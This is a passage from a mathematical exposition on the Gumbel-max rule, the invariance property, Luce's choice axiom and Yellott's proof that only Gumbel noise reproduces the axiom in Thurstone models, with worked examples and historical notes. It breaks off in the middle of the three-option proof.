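Fosgerau and colleagues call this independence the invariance property, and introduce it with the example of people who choose the lunch restaurant they like best. If the property holds, customer satisfaction has the same distribution at every restaurant. When one restaurant improves, it tends to attract the customers who were least happy elsewhere, so average satisfaction also rises at the restaurants they leave.

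In the running example, suppose the options are restaurants and a customer's satisfaction is the total for the restaurant they choose. If restaurant 3 improves enough to double its weight to 0.4, the weights sum to 1.2, and average satisfaction at each of the three restaurants rises by log 1.2, from 0.577 to 0.759. Restaurant 3's existing customers each gain log 2, or 0.693, which raises their average to 1.270. The customers who switch to it average about zero, which brings the restaurant's overall average down to 0.759.

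Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to quality. Customers surveyed at the three restaurants would report being equally satisfied on average, although restaurant 1 had two and a half times the weight of restaurant 3 before the improvement.

Because of this independence, we can also discard draws according to the size of the maximum without changing the proportions. If we keep only draws in which the largest total exceeds 2, about one in eight, the options still win 50, 30 and 20 percent of them. Fosgerau and colleagues apply this to consumers who have an outside option, such as skipping lunch. If the value of the outside option is independent of the other totals, it changes how many people go to a restaurant but not each restaurant's share of them.

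Max-stability is different from independence between the maximum and the winner (the argmax), and a distribution can have either property without the other. Some surveys, including one by Huijben and colleagues, use the word max-stability for this independence. If ten options have equal scores and normal noise, the maximum is independent of the winner by symmetry, but normal noise is not max-stable. Reversed Weibull noise is max-stable, but it has an upper limit. When scores are unequal, the highest totals can come only from the option with the highest score, so the maximum and the winner are not independent.

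Fosgerau and colleagues credit Strauss with showing in 1979 that, among models that add independent noise to fixed scores, only those with Gumbel noise have the invariance property. Other distributions can also have it if the scores and noise are combined in some other way.

### Drawing the winner first

Because the winner and the maximum are independent, we can draw them separately and fill in the losing totals afterwards. Suppose that option $i$ has won with total $M$. This tells us only that each rival's total is below $M$. The rivals' totals therefore remain independent of one another, and each has its original Gumbel distribution cut off at $M$. To draw the total of a losing option $j$, take a fresh uniform number $U_j$ and compute

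$$X_j = -\log\left(e^{-M} - \frac{\log U_j}{w_j}\right).$$

The formula follows from the race. If the maximum is $M$, the first alarm rang at time $e^{-M}$. Alarm $j$ had not yet rung, and because exponential waits are memoryless, its remaining wait is a new exponential variable with rate $w_j$, which is generated by $-\log U_j/w_j$. The sum inside the brackets is the time at which alarm $j$ rings, and the total is minus the logarithm of that time.

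Suppose we know that option 3 won and want to generate noise that could have produced this result. The maximum is a standard Gumbel variable whichever option wins. The uniform number 0.50 gives a maximum of 0.367, which corresponds to a ring at time 0.693. The uniform numbers 0.20 and 0.90 then give the losing totals.

| Option | Further wait | Ringing time | Total | Noise (total minus score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
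| 3 (winner) | none | 0.693 | 0.367 | 1.976 |
| 1 | 3.219 | 3.912 | -1.364 | -0.671 |
| 2 | 0.351 | 1.044 | -0.043 | 1.161 |

These are the same three uniform numbers as in the hand-worked draw, where option 2 won. Here option 2's alarm cannot ring before 0.693, so its total stays below the maximum.

If we don't know the winner, we can draw it with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for instance by interval-cutting. The three totals then have exactly the same joint distribution as if we had added independent noise to every score.

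Maddison's post *Gumbel Machinery* gives short code for the procedure, in reply to Laurent Dinh, who had asked how to recover the noise behind a given sample. The post also includes the obvious alternative of redrawing all the noise until the right option wins. On average, this takes five attempts for option 3 and a million for an option with a one-in-a-million probability. The formula needs one pass through the list in either case.

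A program can also write the losing total as $-\log(e^{-M} + e^{-X'})$, where $X'$ is an ordinary fresh total for option $j$. The result is always below both $M$ and $X'$. Liu derives this form for any noise scale. (Liu's notes misprint the range of the losing totals as running from 0 to the maximum. It should start at minus infinity, since totals can be negative.)

Cutting off the noise from below is useful too. *Fast-MWEM* (Haris, Choi and Laksanawisit, 2026) draws noise for the highest-scoring options, calculates how much noise any other option would need to overtake them, and generates only noise above that level for the rest.

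### From a list to a continuous space

A single point in a continuous space, such as the interval from 0 to 1, usually has probability zero, so its score would be minus infinity. Adding a standard Gumbel number to the log density at every point doesn't work either, because the largest of $n$ such numbers grows like $\log n$, so infinitely many points have no finite maximum.

Regions do have probabilities, and Maddison and colleagues attach the noise to them. Their Gumbel process assigns each region $B$ a random number $G(B)$, which plays the part of the largest total in that region. Let $\mu(B)$ be the weight of the region. The process has to satisfy three conditions:

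- $G(B)$ has a Gumbel distribution with location $\log \mu(B)$.
- The numbers for a region and for the rest of the space are independent.
- The number for two regions combined is the larger of their separate numbers.

Maddison and colleagues adapt this definition from a 2013 master's thesis by Hannes Malmberg on random choice over a continuous set of options.

The conditions are compatible because Gumbel variables are closed under maxima. The highest point of the whole space lies in $B$ when $G(B)$ exceeds the number for everything outside $B$. This is the same comparison as between one option and all the others combined, so its probability is $\mu(B)$ divided by the total weight.

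We cut the interval from 0 to 1, with weight equal to length, at 0.5 and 0.8. The largest values in the three pieces are independent Gumbel variables with locations log 0.5, log 0.3 and log 0.2, like the three totals in the running example. The position of the highest point is a uniform random number, so we can use it as the $U$ of interval-cutting. Interval-cutting and the Gumbel-max rule then choose the same option every time.

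Maddison builds the process from a race in which each ring's position is drawn independently from the distribution. The gaps between successive rings are exponential variables whose rate is the total weight. A ring at time $t$ gives its position the value $-\log t$, and points without a ring get minus infinity. Suppose the uniform numbers used to generate the first three gaps on the interval are 0.20, 0.90 and 0.50, and the positions are 0.65, 0.10 and 0.90.

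| Ring | Time | Value | Position | Option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.609 | -0.476 | 0.65 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.715 | -0.539 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.408 | -0.879 | 0.90 | 3 |

Each option's total is the value of the first ring in its piece. Later rings have lower values, so they can't change these totals. In this draw, three rings happen to be enough to reach all three pieces.

The construction requires a distribution that is easy to sample. To sample from a harder one, Maddison and colleagues adjust each value by adding the target's log density at that point and subtracting the easy distribution's. Suppose the target on the interval has density $2x$, which makes larger numbers more likely. The uniform density is 1, so we add $\log 2x$. The adjusted values are -0.214 at 0.65, -2.149 at 0.10 and -0.291 at 0.90.

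The point 0.65 leads, but a later ring could still overtake it, because the adjustment can be as large as log 2, or 0.693. Suppose the fourth ring comes at time 3. Its value before adjustment is -1.099, so neither it nor any later ring can end up above -0.405. The search can stop, and 0.65 is an exact draw from the density $2x$, although infinitely many points remain unexamined.

Maddison and colleagues prove that when a single bound covers the whole space, as here, the number of points examined has the same distribution as in ordinary rejection sampling, which proposes points and accepts each with a probability that depends on the bound. For the density $2x$, the average is two points. A\* sampling improves on this by splitting the space at each point it examines and using a separate, tighter bound in each part. It draws the largest value in each part from a Gumbel distribution cut off at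 the value just found. The bounds become less useful as the number of dimensions grows. When Maddison and colleagues estimated the centre of a cloud of points contaminated by outliers, one exact sample took about 900 likelihood evaluations in three dimensions and about 4,000 in four.

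## What does Luce's choice axiom say, and why does Gumbel noise satisfy it?

Suppose we remove option 3 from the running example. The other two options had probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, which sum to 0.8, so the missing 0.2 must be redistributed between them. The simplest rule divides both probabilities by 0.8, giving 0.625 and 0.375. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce built a theory of choice on this rule, now called Luce's choice axiom, in a 1959 monograph.

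### The axiom

A menu is the set of options available on one occasion of choice. Write $P_S(i)$ for the probability of choosing option $i$ from menu $S$, and $P_S(R)$ for the probability that the choice falls somewhere in a smaller set $R$. Let $T$ be a menu in which no option is certain to win or lose against another when the two are offered as a pair. For every menu $S$ inside $T$ and every $R$ inside $S$, the axiom requires

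$$P_T(R) = P_T(S)\,P_S(R).$$

When $R$ contains only option $i$, this becomes $P_T(i) = P_T(S)\,P_S(i)$. In the example, $T$ contains all three options and $S$ contains the first two, so 0.5 = 0.8 × $P_S(1)$, and $P_S(1)$ is 0.625. Luce's monograph adds a second clause for pairs in which one option is always chosen. This clause matters only when some probabilities are zero, so for now we assume all are positive.

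Data could contradict the equation, even though it looks like the definition of conditional probability, because its two sides describe choices from different sets of options. $P_T(1)/P_T(S)$ is option 1's share of the choices of option 1 or 2 when option 3 was also on offer. $P_S(1)$ is its share when option 3 was not on offer. People could easily behave differently in the two situations. *Average choice* (Ahn, Echenique and Saito, 2015) recounts Gerard Debreu's 1960 objection that a second recording of the same symphony should compete mainly with the first.

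### Constant odds and fixed weights

With positive probabilities, the axiom is equivalent to a condition on odds: the ratio $P_S(i)/P_S(j)$ is the same on every menu that contains both options. It is also equivalent to the existence of positive weights $v_i$, one per option, such that on every menu

$$P_S(i) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}.$$

To get from the axiom to constant odds, write the equation once for $i$ and once for $j$ and divide. The factor $P_T(S)$ cancels, leaving

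$$\frac{P_T(i)}{P_T(j)} = \frac{P_S(i)}{P_S(j)}.$$

Taking $S$ to be just the pair $i$ and $j$ shows that the odds on any menu equal the odds on the pair.

To get from constant odds to weights, let $v_i$ be the probability of choosing $i$ from the menu of all the options. On any smaller menu $S$, constant odds give $P_S(j)/P_S(i) = v_j/v_i$. Add this up over every $j$ in $S$. The probabilities on the left sum to 1, so

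$$\frac{1}{P_S(i)} = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}{v_i},$$

which is the formula for the weights turned upside down. If there are infinitely many options, no finite menu holds them all, but we can pick one reference option and use every other option's odds against it as its weight.

The last step is from weights back to the axiom. Write $V_S$ for the total weight of menu $S$. Then

$$P_T(i) = \frac{v_i}{V_T} = \frac{V_S}{V_T}\cdot\frac{v_i}{V_S} = P_T(S)\,P_S(i),$$

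and adding this up over the options in $R$ gives the general equation.

The weights are unique up to a common factor, because $v_i/v_j$ must equal the odds of choosing $i$ over $j$. Multiplying all the weights by such a factor doesn't change which item the Gumbel-max rule picks either.

Economists often call the constancy of odds "independence of irrelevant alternatives". This property is easy to confuse with Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name, which concerns choices without randomness.

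### One menu cannot test the axiom

Any list of positive probabilities can be written as a softmax by using their logarithms as scores, so a perfect softmax fit to the choices from one menu is not evidence for Luce's axiom. The axiom restricts the probabilities only when menus vary, because it requires one set of scores to fit every menu.

Suppose that when option 3 disappears, everyone who would have chosen it switches to option 2. Options 1 and 2 then have probability 0.5 each, which is the softmax of two equal scores. The original three probabilities are also a softmax, but option 1's score must exceed option 2's by log(5/3), or 0.511. No single list of scores can therefore produce both sets of probabilities.

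Other kinds of noise can violate the axiom. Suppose we replace the Gumbel noise with exponential noise of mean 1 and choose the scores 0, -0.317 and -0.638. The three options still win with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But when only two options compete, the one with the lower score wins with probability $\tfrac12 e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the gap between their scores, and this disagrees with the axiom.

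| Menu | Option | Luce's axiom | Exponential noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.636 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.714 | 0.736 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.600 | 0.637 |

Someone who only ever needed to choose from the full list could use either kind of noise, provided the scores suited it.

### Pairs, and other incomplete sets of menus

Luce's axiom is empty if the data contain only pairs. The only smaller menus inside a pair are single options, and choosing from one option is no choice at all. But the formula with weights does restrict pairs. Write $p_{ij}$ for the probability that $i$ wins against $j$, which is $v_i/(v_i + v_j)$. For any three options,

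$$p_{12}\,p_{23}\,p_{31} = p_{21}\,p_{32}\,p_{13},$$

because the numerators on both sides multiply to $v_1v_2v_3$ and the denominators are the same. Luce and Patrick Suppes called this the product rule in 1965. In the running example, both sides are 0.107. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, read it as a condition on inconsistent choices: preferring 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 on three separate occasions is exactly as likely as going round the circle the other way.

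Rearranging the rule gives the third pair's odds from those of the other two. The odds of choosing option 1 over option 2 are 5 to 3, and the odds of choosing option 2 over option 3 are 3 to 2. Multiplying these gives odds of 5 to 2 for choosing option 1 over option 3, a probability of 0.714.

Real experiments rarely offer every menu, or even every pair. Suppose we have data on the menu of options 1, 2 and 3, and on a new option 4 paired with each of them. We cannot apply Luce's axiom directly, because no menu lies inside another. The product rule doesn't apply either, because the three pairs don't form a cycle. The data can still contradict the formula with weights. For example, if option 4 ties with option 1, the two must have the same weight, which is 5 if we use the ball counts, so option 2 should beat option 4 with probability 3/8.

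Alós-Ferrer and Mihm generalise the product rule to cover such cases. They consider chains of options that return to their starting point, where each neighbouring pair appears together on some menu of any size. The odds along each chain must multiply to 1. In the example, the odds of 1 against 2 are 5/3, from the three-option menu. The odds of 2 against 4 are 3/5 and the odds of 4 against 1 are 1, both from pairs, so the product is 1. They prove that suitable weights exist for a set of data exactly when the odds along every such chain multiply to 1.

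Without the three-option menu, this experiment could not contradict Luce's axiom. The three pairs that include option 4 don't form a closed chain, so some list of weights fits any probabilities they produce. These pairs still determine the weights up to a common factor, because option 4 links all the others. If no menu or chain of menus connects two groups of options, the data don't determine the ratio between a weight in one group and a weight in the other.

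### How many choices a test needs

Testing for constant odds requires estimating probabilities from a finite number of choices. According to Ahn and colleagues, Luce calculated that a reliable test would need several thousand observations, and he suggested experiments on perception, where a subject can make that many judgements.

The running example gives a feel for the numbers. If the true probabilities of options $i$ and $j$ are $p_i$ and $p_j$, then the odds estimated from $n$ choices have a variance of about

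$$\frac{1}{n}\,\frac{p_i}{p_j^2}\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_j}\right).$$

The true odds of option 1 against option 2 are 1.67. With a thousand choices from each menu, the estimated odds have a standard error of 0.12 on the menu of three and 0.11 on the menu of two. Exponential noise would raise the odds on the menu of two to 1.75, but it takes roughly 17,000 choices from each menu for that difference to reach two standard errors. A large violation is much easier to detect. If everyone who chose option 3 switched to option 2 when option 3 was removed, the odds would fall to 1, and a few hundred choices would be enough to detect the change.

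Estimates of the odds vary widely when one option is rarely chosen. At probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, a thousand choices give an estimate of the odds, 99, with a standard error of about 31. Ahn and colleagues therefore propose a different test for cases where the options are quantities that can be averaged, such as shopping baskets. When two menus that don't overlap (meaning no average of items in one is also an average of items in the other) are combined, the average choice from the combined menu has to lie on the line between the two separate average choices. They prove that this condition, together with a continuity assumption, characterises Luce's formula. Averages can be estimated more stably than ratios, but part of the difference comes from the scale, since the estimated share of the common option, 0.99, has a standard error of only 0.003. A small variance also doesn't guarantee that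 a test will detect a given violation.

### Why the Gumbel-max rule satisfies the axiom

To choose from a smaller menu, the Gumbel-max rule leaves out the totals of the missing options. The remaining totals do not change, since each is an option's own score plus its own noise. In the hand-worked draw, the totals for options 1, 2 and 3 were -1.169, 1.046 and -1.243. Option 2 still wins if we remove option 3, but option 1 wins if we remove option 2 instead.

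The proofs that each option wins with its share of the total weight work for any list of scores, including a shortened one. On menu $S$, option $i$ therefore wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{a_j}},$$

which is Luce's formula with $v_i = e^{a_i}$. Conversely, any choice probabilities that satisfy the axiom come from the Gumbel-max rule with scores $a_i = \log v_i$. The rule and the axiom allow exactly the same sets of probabilities.

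It is tempting to stop at the observation that the other totals stay the same, but this is true of any independent noise, including the exponential noise that failed. The difference lies in the draws that option 3 would have won. They make up a fifth of all draws, and withdrawing option 3 hands each of them to the runner-up. Options 1 and 2 keep the draws they had already won, so for option 1 to end up with 0.625, it has to be the runner-up in 62.5 percent of option 3's wins:

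$$0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.625 = 0.625.$$

With Gumbel noise it is, because which of options 1 and 2 has the larger total is independent of how large that total is, as we saw for the winner and the maximum in general. Knowing that option 3 beat them both therefore changes how large we expect the larger total to be, but not the probability that it belongs to option 1. With exponential noise, option 1 is the runner-up in 68 percent of option 3's wins, so it gains too much.

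The axiom concerns only the choice probabilities on each menu, so it holds whether we draw fresh noise for the smaller menu or reuse the old noise. If we reuse the noise, removing a losing option never changes the winner of that draw.

### Luce's question and Holman and Marley's answer

The idea of a fixed score plus noise is older than Luce's axiom. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each object produces a varying impression, and that a person comparing two objects picks the one with the stronger impression at that moment. In the simplest version, which he called Case V, every object has normal noise with the same variance around its own fixed value. More generally, a Thurstone model adds independent, identically distributed noise of any kind to the fixed scores.

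Thurstone chose the normal distribution provisionally and suggested trying others, such as a triangular one. Yellott remarks that if Thurstone had chosen the Gumbel distribution, he would in effect have discovered Luce's axiom. He was unlikely to think of it, since it became prominent in statistics only with Fisher and Tippett's paper a year later.

Luce noticed in 1959 that his axiom and Case V give almost the same predictions for pairs. If option 1 beats option 2 with probability 0.625, and option 2 beats option 3 with probability 0.6, then the axiom predicts that option 1 beats option 3 with probability 0.714, and Case V predicts 0.716. Separating these predictions by two standard errors would take nearly 200,000 comparisons of options 1 and 3, even if the other two probabilities were known exactly. The models differ more for lopsided pairs. If the first two probabilities are both 0.9,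 the axiom gives option 3 a 1.2 percent chance of beating option 1, and Case V gives it 0.5 percent.

Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick had already explained the resemblance in 1957. They showed that a Thurstone model agrees with the axiom on pairs exactly when the difference between two noise terms has a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal one. In his monograph, Luce asked which noise has logistic differences. He also asked the harder question of whether any noise reproduces the axiom on larger menus as well.

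Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley found that Gumbel noise does both. Luce and Suppes reported the result in 1965 and conjectured that no other well-behaved noise would work. Daniel McFadden and Yellott confirmed the conjecture in the 1970s.

Machine-learning papers tend to credit Gumbel, but the 1954 date that Ruiz and colleagues give is hard to reconcile with this history, since Luce still listed the question as open five years later. It seems fairest to credit Gumbel with developing the theory of the distribution, and Holman and Marley with showing that it produces Luce's probabilities.

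### Options that are never chosen

Luce's formula has no good way to represent an option that people choose from some menus but never from others. Echenique and Saito (2017), in *General Luce Model*, give the example of Alice, who usually chooses wine over beer, but not always. She sometimes chooses soda over beer but never over wine. Soda would need a weight of zero for her never to choose it over wine, but then she would never choose it over beer either.

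The single equation $P_T(R) = P_T(S)\,P_S(R)$ also makes sense when some probabilities are zero, and Luce had stated his axiom in that form in 1957, with no second clause. Alice's choices violate it. Let $T$ be the menu of all three drinks. Alice never chooses soda over wine, so the equation gives soda probability zero on $T$. She sometimes chooses soda over beer, so the probability that she chooses beer or soda from $T$ must also be zero, which means she always chooses wine from the three. The equation applied to wine and beer then implies that she never chooses beer over wine, but she sometimes does.

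*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) works out what the 1957 equation allows if we drop the assumption of positive probabilities. The options fall into ranks, and only those of the highest rank on the menu can be chosen, with probabilities proportional to their weights. The ranking is a standard economic preference, which gives consistent choices without randomness, and the weights only break ties. Luce had called his axiom "a canon of probabilistic rationality", and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues take their theorem as support for that description.

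Alice doesn't fit because her drinks can't be ranked. Wine and beer would have to share a rank, and so would beer and soda, yet she always chooses wine over soda.

The second clause of the 1959 axiom allows Alice's choices. Horan's *Extended Luce Rules* restates the clause as saying that if an option $x$ always loses to some other option in $T$, then deleting $x$ from $T$ leaves the probabilities of all the other options unchanged. Alice satisfies this if she chooses from the three drinks exactly as she would from wine and beer alone. The equation now applies only to menus in which no pair has a certain winner, so it no longer produces the contradiction.

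Some critics at the time thought that this clause dealt with zeros in a "distinctly artificial manner", a phrase Horan quotes from Luce and Suppes. Horan replies with a theorem that uses two further assumptions Luce had made. The first is a form of transitivity: if $x$ beats $y$ at least half the time, $y$ beats $z$ at least half the time, and one of those wins is certain, then $x$ always beats $z$. The second is that whenever one option always beats another, a chain of uncertain comparisons leads from the loser to the winner, with each option chosen at least half the time over the one before it, as beer connects soda and wine. Horan proves that, under these assumptions, a single set of weights determines both which options have zero probability and how the rest share the probability.

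Suppose Alice chooses wine over beer with probability 0.8 and beer over soda with probability 0.75, but never chooses soda over wine. The first two odds are 4 and 3, so the weights of wine, beer and soda are 12, 3 and 1. Luce's formula would then give soda a probability of 1/13 against wine. Echenique and Saito's threshold model instead removes an option whenever another on the menu has more than some fixed multiple of its weight. Any multiple from 4 up to, but not including, 12 reproduces all of Alice's choices.

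Horan offers two readings of the removal step. People may ignore options that are too unlikely to turn out best, or the zero may be an accident of a small sample. If soda really had a 1/13 chance of being chosen over wine, an observer who watched Alice choose twenty times would have about a one in five chance of never seeing her choose soda.

More permissive models let the set of surviving options vary from menu to menu in any way. Echenique and Saito characterise one such model by applying the condition on chains of odds only where the probabilities are positive, and Alós-Ferrer and Mihm extend it to incomplete sets of menus. However, zero probabilities weaken the test. If only one option were ever chosen from each menu, there would be no odds to compare, and the model would fit any pattern of choices.

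In the Gumbel-max rule, a weight of zero becomes a score of minus infinity, which always loses to a finite score. (If every score on the menu is minus infinity, there is no winner, just as Luce's formula becomes 0/0.) Setting soda's score to minus infinity permanently would create the same problem with Alice as a weight of zero, but we can set it for one menu at a time. When wine is available, we replace soda's score of log 1 = 0 with minus infinity before adding the noise. When only beer and soda are available, we keep soda's score at 0, and soda wins a quarter of the time.

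The rule can produce the ranks of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues as a limit, without any infinite scores. Suppose each option has a number $u_i$ for its rank and a total of $u_i + \lambda(a_i + G_i)$, where $\lambda$ is a small positive number. Dividing the totals by $\lambda$ gives the ordinary rule with scores $u_i/\lambda + a_i$. In the running example, let options 1 and 2 have rank 1 and option 3 have rank 0.

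| $\lambda$ | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.572 | 0.343 | 0.084 |
| 0.2 | 0.624 | 0.374 | 0.002 |
| Limit as $\lambda$ approaches 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |

The limit gives the same probabilities as withdrawing option 3. But option 3 still has its weight of 0.2, so it would win half the time on a menu containing only itself and a fourth option of rank 0 and equal weight.

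## Is Gumbel the only noise that gives Luce's axiom?

Gumbel noise is the only kind that gives Luce's axiom, provided that some menus have at least three options and that the noise is independent, identically distributed and added to fixed scores. If every menu has only two options, infinitely many other kinds of noise also satisfy the axiom. Yellott showed both in 1977 for models descended from Thurstone's theory of judgment.

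### Thurstone's theory and its generalisation

Thurstone wanted to measure qualities with no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he supposed that each specimen sets off a reaction in the observer, which he called the discriminal process and whose nature he left open. One specimen seems better than another when their two processes differ, and the result can change when the comparison is repeated.

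In Case V, the processes are normal variables with equal variances, and every pair has the same correlation. Yellott shows that this correlation has no effect on the choices, so we can treat the noise as independent. Equally correlated normal noise behaves like independent noise plus one shared random amount, which does not affect the winner.

The general Thurstone model, in which the noise need not be normal, has four premises:

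- Each option has a fixed score $u_i$, which is the same on every menu.
- The noise terms $X_i$ are independent and share one distribution function $F$, whatever the scores and the menu.
- The person chooses the option with the largest total $u_i + X_i$.
- The difference between two noise terms has a distribution function $D$ that is continuous and strictly increasing along the whole line.

The fourth premise rules out ties. It also means that an option's chance of beating another rises steadily with its lead in score and never reaches 0 or 1. This excludes uniform noise, because a large enough lead would make a win certain. Uniform noise could not produce Luce's formula anyway, since the formula with positive weights never makes a choice certain.

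Whether a model "gives" the axiom has to be judged over all possible scores, because when the scores are equal, any noise of this kind chooses each option equally often, which satisfies the axiom trivially. Yellott therefore lets the scores range over all real numbers and collects every system of choice probabilities the model can produce. Two models are equivalent for $n$ options if they produce the same systems on the menus drawn from those options. With three options, a system contains five free probabilities, one for each of the three pairs and two for the full menu, and a Thurstone model has to produce all five from two score gaps.

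Shifting or rescaling the noise gives an equivalent model, because adjusting the scores can offset the change. Choice experiments can therefore, at best, identify the noise up to shift and scale.

### Pairs require logistic differences

Option $i$ beats option $j$ when $X_j - X_i$ is less than $u_i - u_j$, so $p_{ij} = D(u_i - u_j)$. Let

$$L(x) = \log\frac{D(x)}{1 - D(x)}$$

be the log-odds of winning with a lead of $x$. Under Luce's axiom, odds multiply along a chain of options, so log-odds add. The leads in score add along the same chain. Since the scores can take any values,

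$$L(x + y) = L(x) + L(y) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

This is Cauchy's functional equation. It implies that $L(2x) = 2L(x)$, that $L(x/2) = L(x)/2$, and in general that $L(qx) = qL(x)$ for every fraction $q$. Because $L$ is continuous and increasing, it must be a straight line through the origin, $L(x) = ax$ with $a > 0$. Solving for $D$ gives

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-ax}},$$

the logistic distribution function. Conversely, if $D$ has this form, the weights $v_i = e^{au_i}$ satisfy Luce's formula on every pair, and suitable scores produce any weights we like. A Thurstone model is therefore equivalent to the axiom on pairs exactly when the difference between two noise terms is logistic.

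Other noise fails because its log-odds don't add. When the difference between two noise terms is logistic with $a = 1$, doubling a lead from 1 to 2 also doubles the log-odds, from 1 to 2. If the difference is standard normal, the log-odds rise from 1.67 to 3.76, which is more than double. With exponential noise of mean 1, they rise from 1.49 to 2.62, which is less than double.

The result comes from Adams and Messick's *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models* (1957), and their proof also used a functional equation. Yellott derives it from the more general theorem that two Thurstone models are equivalent on pairs exactly when one difference distribution is a rescaled copy of the other.

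### Why pairs do not determine the noise

We know that Gumbel noise has logistic differences. To see whether other noise does too, we need a tool for working back from a difference to its parts. The characteristic function of a random variable $X$ is

$$f(t) = E\left[e^{itX}\right],$$

where $E$ denotes the average and $t$ is any real number. The complex number $e^{itx}$ is the point at angle $tx$ on a circle of radius 1. So $f(t)$ is what we get if we wrap the number line around the circle and average the positions where the variable lands. The average is a point inside the circle, or on its edge, with a size $|f(t)|$, its distance from the centre, and an angle.

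A variable's characteristic function determines its distribution completely. Adding independent variables multiplies their characteristic functions. Shifting a variable by $b$ multiplies its function by $e^{ibt}$, which rotates each point by the angle $bt$. Replacing $X$ with $-X$ keeps the size and reverses the angle. The difference between two independent copies of $X$ therefore has the characteristic function

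$$f(t)\,f(-t) = |f(t)|^2.$$

Pair comparisons thus determine the size of $f(t)$ at every $t$ but not its angle. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, compares them to X-ray diffraction in crystallography, which also gives the size of a Fourier transform without its angle.

The mirror image of the Gumbel distribution is the easiest alternative to find. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are Gumbel variables, then $-G_1 - (-G_2)$ has the same logistic distribution as $G_1 - G_2$, because that distribution is symmetric about zero. In the running example, mirror-image noise therefore gives exactly the right choice probabilities for every pair, and the errors we saw earlier appear only on the full menu.

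We can build many more alternatives from the light bulbs that explained Euler's constant. The last bulb's lifetime was a sum of independent waits. If $E_1, E_2, \dots$ are independent exponential variables with mean 1, standard Gumbel noise is therefore the limit of

$$E_1 + \frac{E_2}{2} + \frac{E_3}{3} + \dots + \frac{E_n}{n} - \log n.$$

The difference between two such noise terms is a sum of the differences $(E_k - E_k')/k$, and each of these is symmetric about zero. We can reverse the sign of any term we like, in both noises at once, without affecting the distribution of the total difference. Reversing all of them gives the mirror image. Reversing only the even ones gives

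$$X = E_1 - \frac{E_2}{2} + \frac{E_3}{3} - \frac{E_4}{4} + \dots,$$

which has the distribution function $F(x) = 1 - 1/\sqrt{1 + e^{2x}}$. This is neither a Gumbel distribution nor the mirror image of one, yet its differences are exactly logistic.

The same distribution appears in another form in Kotlarski's *On Characterizing the Gamma and the Normal Distribution* (1967), which gives examples of positive variables whose ratios are distributed like those of gamma variables. In the simplest case, $Y$ has density $(1 + y^2)^{-3/2}$ for $y > 0$. The ratio of two independent copies is at most $r$ with probability $r/(1 + r)$, as for two exponential variables. Taking $X = -\log Y$ turns the ratio into a difference and gives the alternating sum.

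Yellott relied on a less convenient example from Laha's *On a problem connected with Beta and Gamma distributions* (1964). Laha asked whether two independent, identically distributed positive variables must be exponential if $Y_1/(Y_1 + Y_2)$ is uniform, which is the same question after taking logarithms. His counterexample has finite moments of every order, but its characteristic function fills a page. Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it. That objection is weaker against Kotlarski's example, whose formula fits on one line.

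(Yellott also reports a theorem of Laha's that would exclude such examples. It says that if the noise has finite moments and is infinitely divisible, meaning that for every $n$ it is a sum of $n$ independent, identically distributed parts, then only the Gumbel distribution and its mirror image have logistic differences. This can't be right as stated. Exponential variables are infinitely divisible, so the alternating sum is too, and all its moments are finite.)

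The three kinds of noise give different choice probabilities when there are three options, even though they all agree with Luce's axiom on every pair. The table compares them using the scores log 0.5, log 0.3 and log 0.2.

| Noise | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Mirror-image Gumbel | 0.533 | 0.298 | 0.170 |
| Alternating sum | 0.507 | 0.299 | 0.194 |

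The alternating sum comes close, giving 0.507 rather than 0.5. Separating the two values by two standard errors would take more than 20,000 choices from the full menu.

Normal noise is an exception. In 1936 Harald Cramér proved that if the sum of two independent variables is normal, both variables are normal. The same holds for differences, so no other noise can reproduce all of Case V's predictions for pairs. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, also from 1927, Thurstone wrote that the normal distribution was "not blindly assumed. It is tested for." Yellott points out that Thurstone seems to have assumed that a successful test on pairs would establish normal noise. That assumption was correct, but Cramér's proof came nine years later. For almost any other distribution, the same assumption would have been wrong or unresolved.

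A Thurstone model and a different mechanism can give the same choice probabilities on pairs. In 1969 the zoologist Richard Dawkins proposed that each option has a threshold, which is lower for options the chooser prefers, and that the chooser's level of excitation is random. If the level exceeds only one threshold, the chooser takes that option, and if it exceeds both, the chooser picks between them at random. If it exceeds neither, a new level is drawn. Yellott proves that on pairs this model is equivalent to a Thurstone model with exponential noise.

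The equivalence does not hold for three options. The least preferred option can win only when the excitation exceeds all three thresholds, and it then wins a third of the time. Making the middle option more attractive does not change how often the least preferred option wins, as long as the middle option stays in the middle. In any Thurstone model, however, raising the middle option's score makes the lowest option win less often.

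### The proof for three options

By Yellott's theorem, a Thurstone model is equivalent to Luce's axiom on menus drawn from a set of three or more options if and only if its noise has a Gumbel distribution, with any location and any positive scale. Holman and Marley had proved the "if" part. For the "only if" part, suppose that noise with characteristic function $f$ gives a model equivalent to the axiom.

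**The scores.** We already know from the pairs that the differences are logistic. Multiplying the noise and the scores by $a$ changes no choices and makes the logistic distribution standard. Each score gap is then the logarithm of the odds:

$$u_i - u_j = \log\frac{v_i}{v_j}.$$

The pairwise choice probabilities determine the scores up to a shared constant. A Thurstone model has one score per option, so the same scores must apply to the full menu.

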